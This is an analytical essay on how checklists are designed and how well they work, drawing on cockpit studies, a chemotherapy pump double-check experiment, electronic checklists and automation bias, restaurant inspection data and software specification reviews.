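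The chance that an item prevents a bad outcome is the chance that the crew omits the step, times the chance that other safeguards miss the omission, times the chance that the check catches it. If a crew omits a step once in 1,000 flights, other safeguards miss one in ten of those omissions, and a check at the pause point catches nine in ten of the omissions they miss, the item prevents a bad outcome on about one flight in 11,000 (0.001 × 0.1 × 0.9). If a reliable warning would reveal almost every omission, or if the crew can't yet see whether the step is done, the benefit is close to zero however dangerous the omission is. The designer then has to weigh the benefit, including how much harm each prevented outcome would have done, against the attention the item takes from the rest of the list.

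Real figures for this calculation are hard to get. Berman recorded 62 faulty set-ups on his 60 flights, too few to give a rate for any one switch because they were spread over all the aircraft's systems. Accident records are more useful for judging severity. Dismukes and Berman (2008), in *Checklists, Monitoring, and Multitasking in Cockpit Operations*, counted 27 major US airline accidents between 1987 and 2001 that investigators attributed mainly to crew error. In five of them, the crew forgot a flight-critical task and the checklist did not catch it. The count does not include flights on which a checklist did catch such an omission.

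Designers mostly have to use judgment to decide which items belong on a checklist, and they may not apply every criterion consistently. The surgical team in *The Checklist Manifesto* left operating room fires off its list because they are rare. Operating on the wrong patient is also rare, but the team kept that check because it is quick. This makes sense if designers weigh a check's benefit against the time it takes, since even a small benefit can justify a few seconds.

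### Three items from the flight deck

Setting the flaps before takeoff easily passes the test. If the crew forgets, the aircraft may crash, and the pilots have few reminders on the ground. Degani and Wiener point out that an aircraft taxis normally with its flaps retracted, and that pilots usually can't see the flaps from the cockpit. A warning should sound when takeoff begins, but it failed at Detroit and Dallas-Fort Worth, and again in Madrid in August 2008. The flap handle, gauge and light are all in front of the crew, so the pilots can check the setting at any time.

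The flap setting is a weaker candidate for the landing checklist. As an aircraft slows down and descends, extending the flaps changes its speed, descent rate and nose angle, so pilots get signs if the flaps aren't extended. Degani and Wiener searched reports from 1983 to 1989 and found none of a crew landing without extending the flaps, though reporting was voluntary, so it may still have happened. They did find many reports of crews missing other duties while running the landing checklist just before touchdown.

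One airline made this worse by telling crews not to call the landing checklist complete until the flaps were fully down. Some crews finished it only 500 feet above the height at which they had to decide whether to land. In one report, a crew was changing to the control tower's radio frequency when the landing gear, the flaps and the checklist all needed attention. The pilots never completed the change, and discovered this only after leaving the runway. Another airline let its crews call the list complete once the first stage of the flaps on the front of the wing was out, which freed them earlier for other work.

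The shoulder harness, the subject of the dispute about length, does worse on the test. Pilots seldom forget it, they can feel whether it is on, and flying without it is more likely to worsen injuries than to cause an accident. The main argument for including it is that the check takes almost no time or effort. An airline would have a stronger argument if it found that its pilots often flew without the harness. The test shows what evidence might change each side's mind, though it doesn't settle the dispute.

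An open cargo door could be very dangerous in flight, but Degani and Wiener thought the doors should not be on the preflight checklist, because the ground crew closes them just before engine start. The flight crew would usually have to defer the item, as with the fuel check at Denver. It belongs on the before-start list, where the flight crew can give a true answer.

Some items can't be checked at any point. Catchpole (2015) counted 21 tasks in the first edition of the surgical checklist, each 2 to 16 words long. Some were easy to check, some needed discussion, and some could not be "checked" at all. Pfeiffer (2020) defines a medication check as a comparison of information from two or more sources, such as a prescription and the label on a bag.

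Under this definition, designers should name the two things the user will compare. For the flaps, these are the handle's position and the setting the crew calculated for this takeoff. An item such as "Discuss any concerns" gives the user nothing to compare. It may start a useful conversation, but a tick beside it shows only that someone thinks the conversation took place.

### What goes first, and what to repeat

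Degani and Wiener recommend putting the most critical items as near the top of the list as possible. A captain usually calls for a list at a quiet moment, so the crew is most likely to complete the first item without interruption. By each later item, a controller, a mechanic or another aircraft has had more time to interrupt. If the chance of an interruption were 2 per cent at each item, a crew would get through one item without interruption 98 per cent of the time, ten items 82 per cent of the time and twenty items 67 per cent of the time.

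On Delta Flight 1141, the flaps item came near the end of the taxi checklist, in a short group of items that followed the start of the last engine. When the crew began starting that engine, they believed three aircraft were ahead of them, but within 15 seconds a controller cleared them onto the runway. The investigators heard a distinct change in how the crew ran the checklist from that point, and thought the pilots were hurrying to avoid a delay on the runway. Degani and Wiener saw other lists with critical items at the end, probably because designers wanted crews to check these settings close to takeoff.

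Putting critical items first can conflict with other sensible ways to order a list. For example, a crew can't check hydraulic pressure before switching on the pumps. Where the order is flexible, Degani and Wiener recommend following the layout of the cockpit, because a consistent path across the panels makes it harder to skip something. They also want the order to match the work of fuellers and cabin crew. When these aims conflict, they would usually put the critical items first. At Detroit, the crew never started the list, so a better order would not have helped.

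Repeating an item on a later list offers some protection against this. The Northwest crew did run its before-takeoff checklist, so the flaps check that the airline had removed from it eight months earlier might have saved them. A second entry on the taxi checklist would not have helped.

Degani and Wiener would repeat only "one or two very critical items", such as flaps and trim, whose correct setting can change during taxi. Crews calculate the flap setting from the aircraft's weight, runway length and other conditions, so a change of runway may require a new setting. The NTSB speculated that the first officer at Detroit had put off extending the flaps until he knew which runway the crew would use. If crews set and check the flaps early and then check them again before takeoff, they have no reason to wait.

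Degani and Wiener acknowledged that this advice conflicts with their advice to keep lists short. They worried that pilots would take an item less seriously if they had to check it several times, and that repeating many items would weaken the checklist as a whole. In their experience, the airlines that repeated items often had long lists already.

Repeating a check might help one item and hurt others. Suppose a single check misses one wrong setting in 100, and that knowing some checks are repeated makes pilots five times as likely to miss an error on any check. Two independent checks of the flaps would then both miss an error one time in 400, which is still better than one careful check. But an error in an item checked only once would get through one time in 20. The flaps would also lose their advantage if pilots answered the second check from memory of the first. Degani and Wiener did not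 measure whether repetition makes crews careless, so their limit of one or two items is a judgement.

### Why "set" is a weak answer

Many of the checklists that Degani and Wiener examined used "set", "checked" or "completed" as the response. In one voluntary report that they reprint, a tired crew was preparing for a late-night takeoff. The first officer would normally have entered a takeoff speed in the autopilot, but the landing speed from the previous flight was still there, and a marker on the airspeed indicator was still in its landing position. When the crew reached that item on the checklist, both pilots looked at the markers, which seemed normal, and one replied, "Checked and set." They noticed the mistake during the takeoff run.

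These pilots looked before they answered, but a familiar arrangement was enough for them to say "set". To answer "125", a pilot would have had to find a number. The pilot who filed the report recommended "what you see" responses, such as "Altimeters, 30.10", and noted that they take no longer to say. Degani and Wiener's opening guideline is likewise that the response should give the item's status or value. They also recommend that pilots read out their takeoff and landing speeds, partly because doing so helps them prepare mentally.

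If a pilot responds with a value instead of "set", the other pilot can compare it with the paperwork, and investigators have a better record. But the pilot can still give the value from memory, as with the false "Fifteen, fifteen, green light" on Flight 1141.

Answering a checklist item with a value instead of "set" should work best when the value varies. Takeoff speeds depend on the aircraft's weight, and the altimeter setting depends on the air pressure that day, so a pilot can't answer correctly from habit. If the flap setting is nearly always 15, "fifteen" can become as automatic as "set". The cases Degani and Wiener describe support this distinction, although their guideline doesn't make it.

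The older wording also persisted in Boeing's electronic checklists, for which Boorman (2001) gave "Flaps" with the response "Set" as a typical item. Conroy and colleagues recommend different responses for different purposes. When a team carries out a procedure together, they want each person to name the task just done and add "check" or "complete", so that the person reading the checklist knows the call was heard and acted on. When someone is looking for errors in a treatment plan, they want that person to write down the actual value, with the upper and lower limits printed nearby so that a dose outside them is easier to notice. Their guideline is a professional consensus, and they cite no comparison of written values with ticks.

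Even a well-worded checklist can get vague answers. Degani and Wiener heard pilots reply "Fuel, we are OK" or give a thumbs-up. Some pilots found the official wording cumbersome, while others wanted to sound individual or show how competent they were. A colleague who hears "we are OK" can't compare the amount of fuel with the amount the flight needs.

Manufacturers can add to the confusion by using different names for the same control. The switch for starting an engine might be called a master switch, master lever, start lever or engine switch, depending on the aircraft. One airline standardised the names in its checklists and manuals to help pilots who moved between types.

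### Items with several parts

"Pressurization?" is a poor challenge for a similar reason. In Berman and Dismukes' example, the captain answered "Set" after looking at one selector on a panel with several controls. Something else on the panel may be set wrong, and the first officer can't tell from the answer how much the captain checked.

When the response to the landing gear item is "Down, three green", a colleague can hear if the pilot leaves out the lights. Berman and Dismukes advise having a separate response for each part of an item, which lets colleagues hear other omissions too, though a pilot can still recite all the parts without looking.

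Users may also recombine items that a designer has separated. Degani and Wiener saw pilots read out several challenges at once and get a string of answers. They cite a study of nuclear plant operators who performed several steps and then ticked them off together. This is faster, but people must then remember which steps they have done, which a checklist is supposed to make unnecessary.

### Pointing and touching

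Degani and Wiener also recommend touching or pointing to each control during the check. They reasoned that the hand guides the eye and keeps it from wandering to a neighbouring display. If someone interrupts the crew, the physical path across the panels may also help the pilots remember where they stopped.

As partial support, Degani and Wiener cite a 1975 experiment by Booher on instructions for operating a control panel. People were most accurate when pictures helped them select and organise their actions and words confirmed the specific tasks. From this, Degani and Wiener inferred that pilots would benefit from combining a route across the cockpit with a spoken list. But Booher tested ways of presenting instructions, not whether pointing makes people notice wrong settings.

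A gesture can become automatic too. On some flights, Degani and Wiener saw a pilot touch the checklist card without taking it from its slot, and the crew then ran the list from memory. Pilots could likewise get into the habit of pointing to a switch without checking its position.

The advice about order, repetition, stated values and pointing comes mainly from observation, incident reports and general psychology. Degani and Wiener did not plant wrong settings to test which wording or gesture helped crews find them.

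### Ten nurses and two checklists

In *Checking it twice*, White and colleagues (2010) planted errors in a study with an outpatient chemotherapy unit, where one nurse programmed a portable pump to deliver a drug and another checked it. The researchers first observed 13 nurses for 30 hours to learn how they used the unit's existing checklist.

The form was supposed to make the second nurse's check independent by having that nurse copy the values from the pump before looking at the drug label or the doctor's order. But the form began with the total dose and the duration of the infusion, which the pump did not show. Nurses therefore had to look at the label or order first, and then went back and forth between the documents and the pump. By the time they read a pump setting, they already knew what it should be. They also did not routinely check the patient's identity, even though the form had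 an instruction at the top to compare the label with the patient's armband.

The researchers made three changes. They rearranged the first six items to match the order of the pump's screens. They added a specific item for comparing the name and medical record number on the armband with those on the medication label. They also added a reminder of the "five rights" of giving medication (the right patient, drug, dose, route and time), with a stop sign and the question "Knowing all you know, does this order make sense to you?"

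Ten nurses then used both checklists in a laboratory set up like their unit, and half of them used the old one first. Each nurse checked seven pumps with each list while also looking after patients. Three actors played the nurse who had programmed the pumps and two patients, and a mannequin served as another patient. The actors interrupted with unscripted conversation, and two observers recorded which errors each nurse found.

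| Planted error | Relevant instruction | Found with old list | Found with new list |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pump wrongly programmed | Copy and compare specific values, in a different order on each list | 51 of 60 | 48 of 60 |
| Wrong patient | Old: general instruction at the top; new: specific item | 3 of 20 (15%) | 16 of 20 (80%) |
| Label did not match order | Check the label against the order | 9 of 20 (45%) | 12 of 20 (60%) |
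| Order clinically wrong | Old: none; new: stop and ask whether it makes sense | 0 of 30 | 0 of 30 |

The specific identity item had by far the largest effect, raising detection by 65 percentage points. Both lists were used under the same conditions and for the same kind of error, so this is the experiment's strongest comparison. But the instruction's placement changed along with its wording. The old form had an instruction about the armband at the top, outside the list of items. The new form named the two pieces of information and made comparing them a separate step in the list. Either change could have helped, and the experiment can't separate their effects.

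For label errors, the nurses had only a general instruction to compare the label with the order, with no mention of the drug, the dose or any other detail. They detected 45 per cent of these errors with the old list and 60 per cent with the new one, a difference that was not statistically significant. White and colleagues concluded that specific instructions work better, since nurses found most of the errors covered by more detailed items. This is plausible, but a label error may be harder to notice than a wrong patient or a wrong pump setting. A fairer test would give nurses the same label errors with either the general instruction or a list of details to compare.

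Both checklists had the nurses copy the pump's values, and the nurses found most of the programming errors with either one. This fits the advice to record a value instead of writing "checked", but the nurses didn't try a version with ticks for comparison. Even with detailed items, they missed a substantial minority of the errors.

The paper's figures for programming errors are inconsistent. White and colleagues give the old checklist's detection rate as 90 per cent, but 51 out of 60 is 85 per cent. They also report that nurses found 49 of 130 errors overall (38 per cent) with the old list and 71 (55 per cent) with the new one, but the counts for the four kinds of error add up to 63 (48 per cent) and 76 (58 per cent).

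The published percentages match the simple average of the four detection rates, which weights each kind of error equally even though there were three times as many programming errors as wrong-patient errors. The overall improvement could therefore be about 10 percentage points instead of 17. Anyone who needs the exact totals can check the correction that the journal links to the article. The counts and percentages for wrong-patient errors agree, so the discrepancy does not affect the main result.

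### Why the reordered list did not help

Nurses found slightly fewer programming errors when the list followed the pump's screens, though the difference was not significant. White and colleagues had expected them to find more, because the nurses would read the settings before knowing what to expect.

The researchers' explanation was that the nurse's expectations now affected a later step. After copying a wrong value from the pump, the nurse still had to compare it with the label, and could overlook a difference because they now expected the label to match. The new order kept the nurse from knowing the right value while reading the pump, but it did not make the later comparison independent.

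The reordering may still have made the checklist easier to use. The average check took 1 minute 55 seconds with the new list and 2 minutes 16 seconds with the old one, even though the nurse had to go to the patient's bedside to complete the new list. The difference in time was not significant, but nurses commented that the new list seemed easier. They were more familiar with the old list, which had been in use for several months, so familiarity can't explain why they did better with the new one.

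The detection rates probably do not apply directly to a normal working day. By the paper's counts, each nurse faced 13 errors in seven pump checks, or almost two per check, which gave them good reason to look carefully. In ordinary work, most pumps would be correct, and after a few hundred checks nurses could come to do the armband item automatically as well. White and colleagues acknowledged that a short simulation could not show how the new list would affect nurses over time.

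Specific items also help only if people carry them out. In a later hospital simulation, *Opioid Room of Horrors* (2025), participants completed a median of one of the seven items in a medication double-check. Just under half checked the dose, and fewer than 30 per cent performed any of the other items. Sixty per cent noticed that the name on the patient's wristband did not match the electronic record. The simulation didn't compare different wordings of the items.

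### Why "does this make sense?" found nothing

None of the nurses found any of the clinical errors, with or without the prompt to stop and think. This makes a large benefit from the prompt unlikely, but it doesn't rule out a small one. If the prompt had helped nurses find one error in ten, they would still have missed all 30 about 4 per cent of the time, assuming that finding one error didn't affect the chance of finding another.

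Nurses could find a wrong pump setting by comparing two numbers in view, but to find a clinical error they had to compare the order with what they knew about chemotherapy and the patient. White and colleagues thought it might be unrealistic to expect people to switch from a series of mechanical comparisons to this kind of thinking. They suggested separating the two tasks and finding other ways to support clinical judgement. Their experiment tested only the general prompt, so it doesn't show whether a more specific clinical question would have worked.

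Another simulation found a similar but smaller difference between simple and complex errors. PSQH's *Published Review of Independent Double Checks Shouldn’t Dissuade Providers From Using Them* describes a randomised experiment by Douglass and colleagues (2018), in which a double check was better than a single check at detecting that someone had picked up the wrong vial. It was also better at detecting a dose that was wrong for the patient's weight, but the improvement was smaller. Choosing the right vial mainly involves matching names, while checking the dose also requires a calculation.

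Designers can sometimes turn part of a judgement into a comparison. A form could have the nurse write down the patient's weight, the ordered dose per kilogram and the range that the treatment protocol allows, instead of asking whether a chemotherapy order makes sense. An approving leader could compare the total in a report's summary with the total in its main table, instead of answering "Is this report sound?" Items like these follow from the contrast in White's results and from Conroy's advice to print the limits beside the value, but neither tested them on clinical errors. Comparing a dose with a range would also catch only doses outside that range. If the dose is within the range but the patient should not receive the drug at all, the nurse could complete every comparison correctly and miss the error.

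## Who should read, who should answer, and what can software take over?

Somebody has to look at the control even when a checklist item is well worded, and on an airliner two people are supposed to. According to Dismukes and Berman, the pilot who is not flying, called the monitoring pilot, usually reads the checklist, and the flying pilot answers.

Both pilots have reasons not to look at what they are checking. The reader has to find the line on the card again after looking up. On one of Berman's flights, a first officer never looked up to verify the switches on the overhead panel. The flying pilot is busy with the aircraft, and Degani and Wiener noticed that pilots answered from memory especially in demanding phases such as the approach. Each pilot assumes the other has looked, the reader because the answer sounds right and the flying pilot because the reader doesn't object.

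Berman recorded 113 occasions when a pilot omitted a required verification of any kind, and colleagues corrected only one of them. Some checklists, such as the Republic Airlines climb list, don't require a second pilot to check the items, because the monitoring pilot both reads and answers.

### Captains correct more than first officers do

Captains caught 27.9 per cent of the flying pilot's deviations when they were monitoring, while first officers in the same role caught 12.1 per cent. Captains and first officers corrected nearly the same number of deviations (64 and 65), but first officers were the monitoring pilot on 37 of the 60 flights. These figures cover deviations of every kind, including flying and navigation, so they don't show how large the gap is for checklists alone.

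To catch a colleague's deviation, a pilot has to notice it and then say something. First officers would catch about 12 per cent of deviations if they noticed 24 per cent and mentioned half of those, or if they noticed 15 per cent and mentioned four-fifths. Berman could see only whether someone spoke up, so he couldn't tell these cases apart. First officers may also have been monitoring on harder flights, since Dismukes and Berman note that captains may choose to fly when the weather is bad.

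Dismukes and Berman cite an NTSB study that found inadequate monitoring or challenging in 84 per cent of major airline accidents attributed to crew error over 12 years. Here too, the reports did not contain enough information to tell whether pilots had missed an error or noticed it and kept quiet.

In simulator studies that Dismukes and Berman cite, researchers asked pilots why they had not challenged an error. Both captains and first officers most often said that they had noticed it but thought it too minor. The next most common reason was that they had not noticed it. First officers tended to hint, whereas captains gave commands, and first officers were less likely to challenge an error if doing so would embarrass the captain. Reluctance to speak therefore probably explains part of the difference between the ranks, though nobody has measured how much.

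If an office copies this procedure by having an aide read out the items and a senior official answer them, the aide is in the first officer's position and has to contradict a superior to be useful.

### Giving the junior pilot something to say

Dismukes and Berman suggest that airlines should require callouts that name the fault and its size, such as "20 knots fast". During 11 of the approaches Berman watched, the aircraft was outside the airline's limits for a stable approach, for example because it was too fast or too high. Eight of those crews continued past the point where the rules required them to abandon the landing, although all eight aircraft were stable before touchdown. No monitoring pilot on the observed flights named both the fault and its size, and the airlines did not require it.

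A specific callout tells an overloaded pilot what to fix. It may also be easier for a first officer to say, because reading out a number is less personal than criticising the captain's flying. Dismukes and Berman mention an earlier proposal for a fixed scale of responses, in which the monitoring pilot asks a question, then alerts, then challenges, and finally gives an emergency warning. They also admired captains who told a new first officer to expect errors and added, "it is your job to catch them and point them out".

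Some airlines also use pointing for changes of altitude. One pilot points to the new setting while the other confirms it aloud.

Crews also seem to improve as they get to know each other. Pilots on their first day together made an average of 18.6 deviations of all kinds per flight, compared with 13.9 for other pairs. Dismukes and Berman suggest that pilots who know each other coordinate better and may feel more comfortable correcting each other. That is a reason to be careful about using a stranger as the second checker, although a stranger might share fewer of the first person's expectations.

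People don't always make required callouts. Pilots were supposed to announce "1,000 feet to go" shortly before levelling off, and Dismukes and Berman estimate that they missed this call about a third of the time. Often the monitoring pilot spoke only after an automatic chime had sounded at the same height, although the call was meant to be independent of the chime. If a pilot has set the automation wrongly, the chime may not sound, and a pilot who is waiting for it may not make the call.

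Dismukes and Berman proposed studying a different approach, which would accept that the chime prompts the call and focus on preventing wrong altitude settings. They tested none of these remedies.

### A list that records ticks and a list that senses switches

A paper checklist gives the reader extra work. The FAA (2023) notes that pilots have to hold the card and keep their place with a thumb, which tends to move on even when they can't complete an item. Dismukes and Berman describe one major airline's mechanical solution. Each item had a light beside it that the pilot switched off when the item was done, so the pilot could see at a glance whether anything was left.

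*The Development of Guidance on the Design, Presentation and Use* (Nicholls and Leathley, 2000) calls the two kinds of electronic checklist stand-alone and sensed. A stand-alone list responds only to what the crew enters, while a sensed list also receives signals from the aircraft's systems or cockpit switches.

*Commercial Aircraft Electronic Checklists* (Myers, 2016), a literature review, lists four errors that electronic checklists are meant to reduce: pilots forget which item they are on, skip items after an interruption, forget to return to an item they put off, or say they have done an item when they haven't. A stand-alone electronic list can help with the first three by keeping the crew's place. It can't detect the fourth, because it accepts a tick whether or not the item was done. If the hospital with the missing pacemaker leads had put its form on a tablet, the tablet would have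 shown the leads as present.

On a sensed list, a pilot can't turn the flaps item green by touching the screen if the flaps are in the wrong position. According to *Safety Benefits of Electronic Checklists* (Boorman, 2001), electronic lists reduce or eliminate several of the errors that crews make with paper. In an unpublished simulator study cited by Myers, Boeing found 46 per cent fewer errors with electronic lists than with paper. Boeing also judged that its most advanced design, which warns crews about unfinished lists, could have prevented 19 accidents between 1978 and 2001.

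These figures come from the manufacturer. The 46 per cent doesn't show whether crews got better at finding wrong settings or mainly at keeping their place, and the accident count depends on judging what crews would have done with equipment they didn't have. Berman's observations can't settle the matter because only one of the 60 flights he observed had an electronic checklist.

Sensing also lets pilots skip the items already shown in green and go straight to the white ones, which shortens the list. Dismukes and Berman worried that pilots would become careless about the flow because the list would show them whatever they had left undone. They also wanted pilots to keep up their paper-checklist habits for when the electronic list is out of service.

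### Should people check what a computer already monitors?

Boeing left items off the 757's normal checklist if the alerting system would report them, and the industry was divided over this rule. Degani and Wiener report that supporters argued that a computer monitors more reliably than a person, and that a shorter list takes less work and leaves less time for interruptions.

Objectors pointed to Northwest 255 and Delta 1141, where the takeoff warnings failed to sound. If the warning fails and the crew hasn't checked, nothing reveals the mistake.

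The two accidents are weaker support for human checking than they first appear, because both airlines had the flaps on a checklist and human checking also failed on both flights.

Suppose, using invented figures, that a warning fails to sound for one wrong setting in 1,000 and a careful human check misses one in 100. The computer alone then misses a tenth as many wrong settings as the person alone, which is Boeing's argument. If the two fail independently, only one wrong setting in 100,000 gets past both, which is the objectors' argument. But if pilots stop looking because they trust the warning, the human check adds almost nothing and still takes time. So which side is right depends on whether people still check carefully when they know a computer is checking too.

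A sensed checklist may fail more safely than a warning if the sensor stops sending a signal and the item stays white, because the pilot then has a reason to look. But a sensor that wrongly shows the item as complete would be as misleading as a warning horn that fails to sound.

### Paper and two electronic lists in a simulator

NASA researchers compared these designs directly. In *Electronic checklists*, Degani and Palmer (1991) had twelve two-pilot crews from one US airline fly a series of short trips in a simulator. Four crews used a paper list, and the other eight were split evenly between two electronic lists that differed in how much the pilots had to do. Segal (1994) describes the equipment in detail in *Effects of Checklist Interface on Non-verbal Crew Communications*.

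With the manual version, a pilot touched each item on a screen to acknowledge it, and the system then checked the aircraft. The list moved on if the item was complete; otherwise the item turned amber. With the automatic version, the system checked the items it could sense, about 70 per cent of them, as soon as the pilot called up the list, and showed the completed ones in green. The pilots had to deal only with the incomplete items and those the system couldn't sense, such as notifying the cabin.

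Crews using the automatic list finished the after-start checklist significantly faster than both other groups, while the manual list was no faster than paper. An experienced pilot who sat in the cockpit also rated the crews with the automatic list highest, on a scale from 1 to 5.

| Observer's rating | Paper | Manual electronic | Automatic electronic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Communication and decisions | 3.88 | 3.83 | 4.3 |
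| Managing workload | 3.1 | 3.6 | 3.75 |
| Checklists, procedures and aircraft handling | 3.7 | 3.6 | 4.2 |

The results were different on the last flight. Just after takeoff, an engine fire warning came on for nine seconds and went out. Birds had damaged both engines, and the right one was producing very little thrust, so shutting down the left one was a mistake. One of the four crews with paper lists did this, compared with five of the eight crews with electronic lists. All twelve crews landed safely.

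Aviation Today's *Safety in Avionics Blindly Following the Computer* (2000) reports that 25 per cent of paper crews and 75 per cent of those with automatic sensing shut down an engine, which is probably the same result. If so, three of the four automatic crews and two of the four manual crews made the mistake, which would fit the idea that more automation made it more likely.

With so few crews, the pattern could easily be due to chance. If the type of list made no difference and six of the twelve crews were going to shut down the left engine anyway, at most one of those six would be in the paper group about 27 per cent of the time. The observer's ratings could also be biased, because the observer could see which list each crew was using.

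Still, a plausible explanation for the mistake is that the crews who made it discussed too little information about the state of the aircraft. Segal reports that the crews who left both engines running had discussed more. Mosier, Palmer and Degani (1992), in *Electronic Checklists*, accordingly warned that lists which track skipped items may solve some problems and create others, because a more automatic list may discourage crews from gathering information themselves. Degani and Palmer also reported evidence of a possible drawback to a list that fully duplicates the crew's own monitoring. A crew could be rated well for running checklists and still make a bad decision about an engine, since the list could track the steps without showing which engine was damaged.

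Pilots learn a good deal from watching each other's hands, and Segal was interested in whether automation might also remove this. In one voluntary report, a captain saw a new first officer about to transmit on the wrong radio channel and reached over to correct it. When software completes an item silently, the second pilot has no movement to notice. Segal expected crews with the automatic list to show less of this visible activity than crews with the manual one, but the two groups did not differ significantly.

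### Two people and a computer

A second person does not necessarily catch what software misses. Skitka, Mosier and Burdick compared two-person crews with people working alone. The crews were as likely as individuals to overlook a problem that the automated equipment had failed to report, and as likely to follow an automated instruction that other information contradicted. Training about over-reliance on automation made people less likely to follow such instructions, but no less likely to overlook unreported problems.

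That difference makes sense, because a wrong instruction at least gives a person something to compare with the other instruments. When no alert comes, the person has to decide to look without any prompt, and an ordinary checklist item is meant to provide one.

People also misjudge how they will behave. Aviation Today describes a simulation in which nearly all the pilots shut down an engine after a false fire message from the alerting system, even though the experimenters had reminded them beforehand of five other signs of an engine fire. On a questionnaire afterwards, the same pilots wrote that such a message was not enough by itself to diagnose a fire.

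### Lists that adapt

A sensed list can also change with the situation. At its simplest, the software brings up the right list at the right time, as on the Boeing 787. Dismukes and Berman expected the next generation of normal checklists to move deferred items to a later list automatically, which would have helped the crew at Denver who took off without fuelling.

Emergencies are harder for software, which has to select a list that fits the problem. In Myers's example, the B-2 bomber's display shows individual warnings but can't connect them to a larger fault, so the crew has to do that from experience. Myers also notes that no checklist, on paper or on a screen, covers every situation a crew might meet. A list that has adapted to the wrong problem could hide the items the crew needs.

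In its guidance on electronic checklists, which Myers quotes, the FAA advises that some spoken callouts may still be necessary so that both pilots know the state of the aircraft, even when the system could confirm the items without them.

Software could check that the totals in a report's summary match those in the main table, but no automatic check can establish whether the recommendation is sound. A second AI system could judge the recommendation, but its judgment would be an opinion. If the approval form showed both results as the same green tick, the person signing couldn't tell which one was an opinion.

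## Do checklists help people who inspect documents or make judgements?

A pilot can look at a gauge to check that an aircraft's flaps are at the correct setting for that takeoff, but much of what people write in reports has no correct answer to check against. Suppose a report on a city's buses includes the sentence "Complaints fell by 12 per cent." A reader can check it against the table of complaints. To check "The new timetable caused the fall", the reader needs to know what else changed that year. Two careful readers can disagree about "The city should extend the timetable to other routes" even if both have read the whole report.

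Checklist items for documents differ in the same way. A comparison item names two things the reader can see, such as a percentage in the text and a row in a table, and the reader checks whether they agree. A judgement item, such as "Is the conclusion justified?", requires the reader to evaluate something without naming anything to compare it with.

Documents can also go wrong in less predictable ways. An aircraft has a fixed set of controls, so a designer can list the important ones in advance, but an error in a report can be anywhere and may be something the writer left out. Most flight-deck advice is meant to make pilots look, on the reasonable assumption that they will usually recognise a wrong setting when they see it, whereas a reader can study a wrong sentence carefully without noticing the error.

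### A checklist for half the food code

Restaurant inspectors deal with both kinds of item. They compare the temperature of stored food with a limit, but they also judge whether food is "in good condition". In 2005, the public health department for Seattle and King County changed the form its inspectors used to record violations. In *Do Checklists Make a Difference?*, Ho, Sherman and Wyman (2018) used the change as a natural experiment, in which an ordinary administrative decision happens to create a useful comparison.

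Until then, inspectors had written down whatever violations they noticed of the health code's roughly 50 items. The new form made them mark every "red" item, about half of the total, as in or out of compliance. The department linked these items most closely to food poisoning. Inspectors still wrote down only the violations they noticed among the other half, the "blue" items.

Inspectors cited the average red item in 1.2 per cent of inspections before the change and 1.1 per cent afterwards. We can learn little about the checklist from these figures alone, because restaurants might have become cleaner or inspectors more lenient over the same years. But the same inspectors also checked the blue items in those years, without a checklist, so the change in the blue rate shows roughly what would have happened to the red items anyway. The blue rate fell from 4.4 to 4.2 per cent. The red rate therefore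 fell by 0.1 of a percentage point less than the blue rate, a small difference in the checklist's favour. Researchers call this method difference-in-differences, because it subtracts one change from another.

The method works only if the red and blue rates would have moved together without the checklist. They did move together before 2005, when both were nearly flat. Ho and colleagues also restricted the comparison to 15 items whose meaning did not change when the department revised its code. Their main analysis covered 95,087 inspections by 37 inspectors and allowed for differences between restaurants and between inspectors. The checklist had no detectable effect on how often inspectors cited the red items, and it did not make inspectors more consistent with each other.

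The result does not rule out a small benefit. In the simplest version of the analysis, the checklist's estimated effect on the log odds of a citation was −0.01, with a standard error of 0.07. The upper end of the 95 per cent confidence interval is therefore an odds ratio of *e*^(−0.01 + 1.96 × 0.07), or about 1.14. The checklist could have raised the odds of a citation by up to 14 per cent, which would increase a rate of 1.2 per cent to just under 1.4 per cent.

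King County's inspectors cited hand-washing violations in 3 per cent of inspections, while federal inspectors saw them on 76 per cent of visits. Ho and colleagues therefore doubt that the checklist failed because inspectors were already catching every violation.

They conclude that a reminder does little by itself, and that earlier successes probably depended on what came with the checklist. In the best-known surgical study, complications fell from 11 to 7 per cent after eight hospitals introduced the WHO list. But those hospitals had applied to take part, and they also received training materials and figures on their own failures. King County's inspectors had no training in using the checklist, and they worked alone when recording violations, so the list could not improve teamwork. Many may also have been set in their habits, as half the food programme's staff had been in the job for at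 least 15 years when Ho looked in 2017.

The wording of the items suggests another reason, which the study did not test. For one red item, inspectors had to mark whether food was "in good condition, safe and unadulterated". Having to mark a box may remind them to think about the food, but the wording doesn't specify what to look at or what to compare the food with.

Inspectors did start citing one item much more often, the requirement that all food workers have safety training. Its citation rate rose from 7.5 to 11 per cent of inspections after the department changed it from blue to red and moved it from near the end of the form to second place. Ho and colleagues think inspectors cited it more because it now looked important. It was also unusually easy to verify, since trained workers have a card. Because this was the only such item, and its colour, position and format all changed together,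 nobody can tell which change mattered. It is also unclear whether the increase was good for public health, because the evidence that such training changes how workers behave is mixed.

Jin and Lee's *Inspection Technology, Detection, and Compliance* reports that in Florida, by contrast, restaurant inspectors detected 11 per cent more violations after the state introduced a handheld device that reminded them of 1,000 possible ones. The device may also have made violations easier to record, so the reminders may not account for the whole increase. The two results are also closer than they seem, since an 11 per cent effect is within the uncertainty of the Seattle estimate. Together they suggest that reminding inspectors has a modest benefit at most.

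Ho and colleagues also searched for every study, in any field, that measured the effects of checklists. They found 79, of which 68 were about healthcare and none about aviation. In randomised medical trials, 11 outcomes were significantly better with a checklist, 9 showed no clear difference and 1 was worse. In randomised software experiments, no outcome was better, 2 were worse, 5 showed no clear difference and 4 had too little information to classify.

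### Three ways to read a specification

The software experiments are the closest match to reviewing a draft. Reviewers look for faults in a specification, which describes what a program must do, before programmers write any code. In 1995, Porter, Votta and Basili published an experiment in which 48 graduate students did this in teams of three. *Comparing Detection Methods For Software Requirements Inspections*, by Porter and Votta, reports a repeat of the experiment with 18 professional developers.

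All the reviewers received a description of the general types of fault, and some teams had no other help. In other teams, all three members also used the same checklist, which the researchers had compiled from several industrial ones. In the remaining teams, each member followed a different "scenario", a step-by-step procedure for finding one class of fault. Each team reviewed two specifications, with up to two hours to read each. The one for a water-level monitor contained 42 known faults and the one for a car's cruise control contained 26, none of them planted by the researchers.

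The table gives the average share of known faults that teams found, calculated from the team-by-team results.

| Method | Students | Professionals |
|---|---|---|
| Types of fault only | 37% (13 inspections) | 25% (4 inspections) |
| Checklist | 33% (8 inspections) | 16% (4 inspections) |
| Scenarios | 51% (11 inspections) | 38% (4 inspections) |

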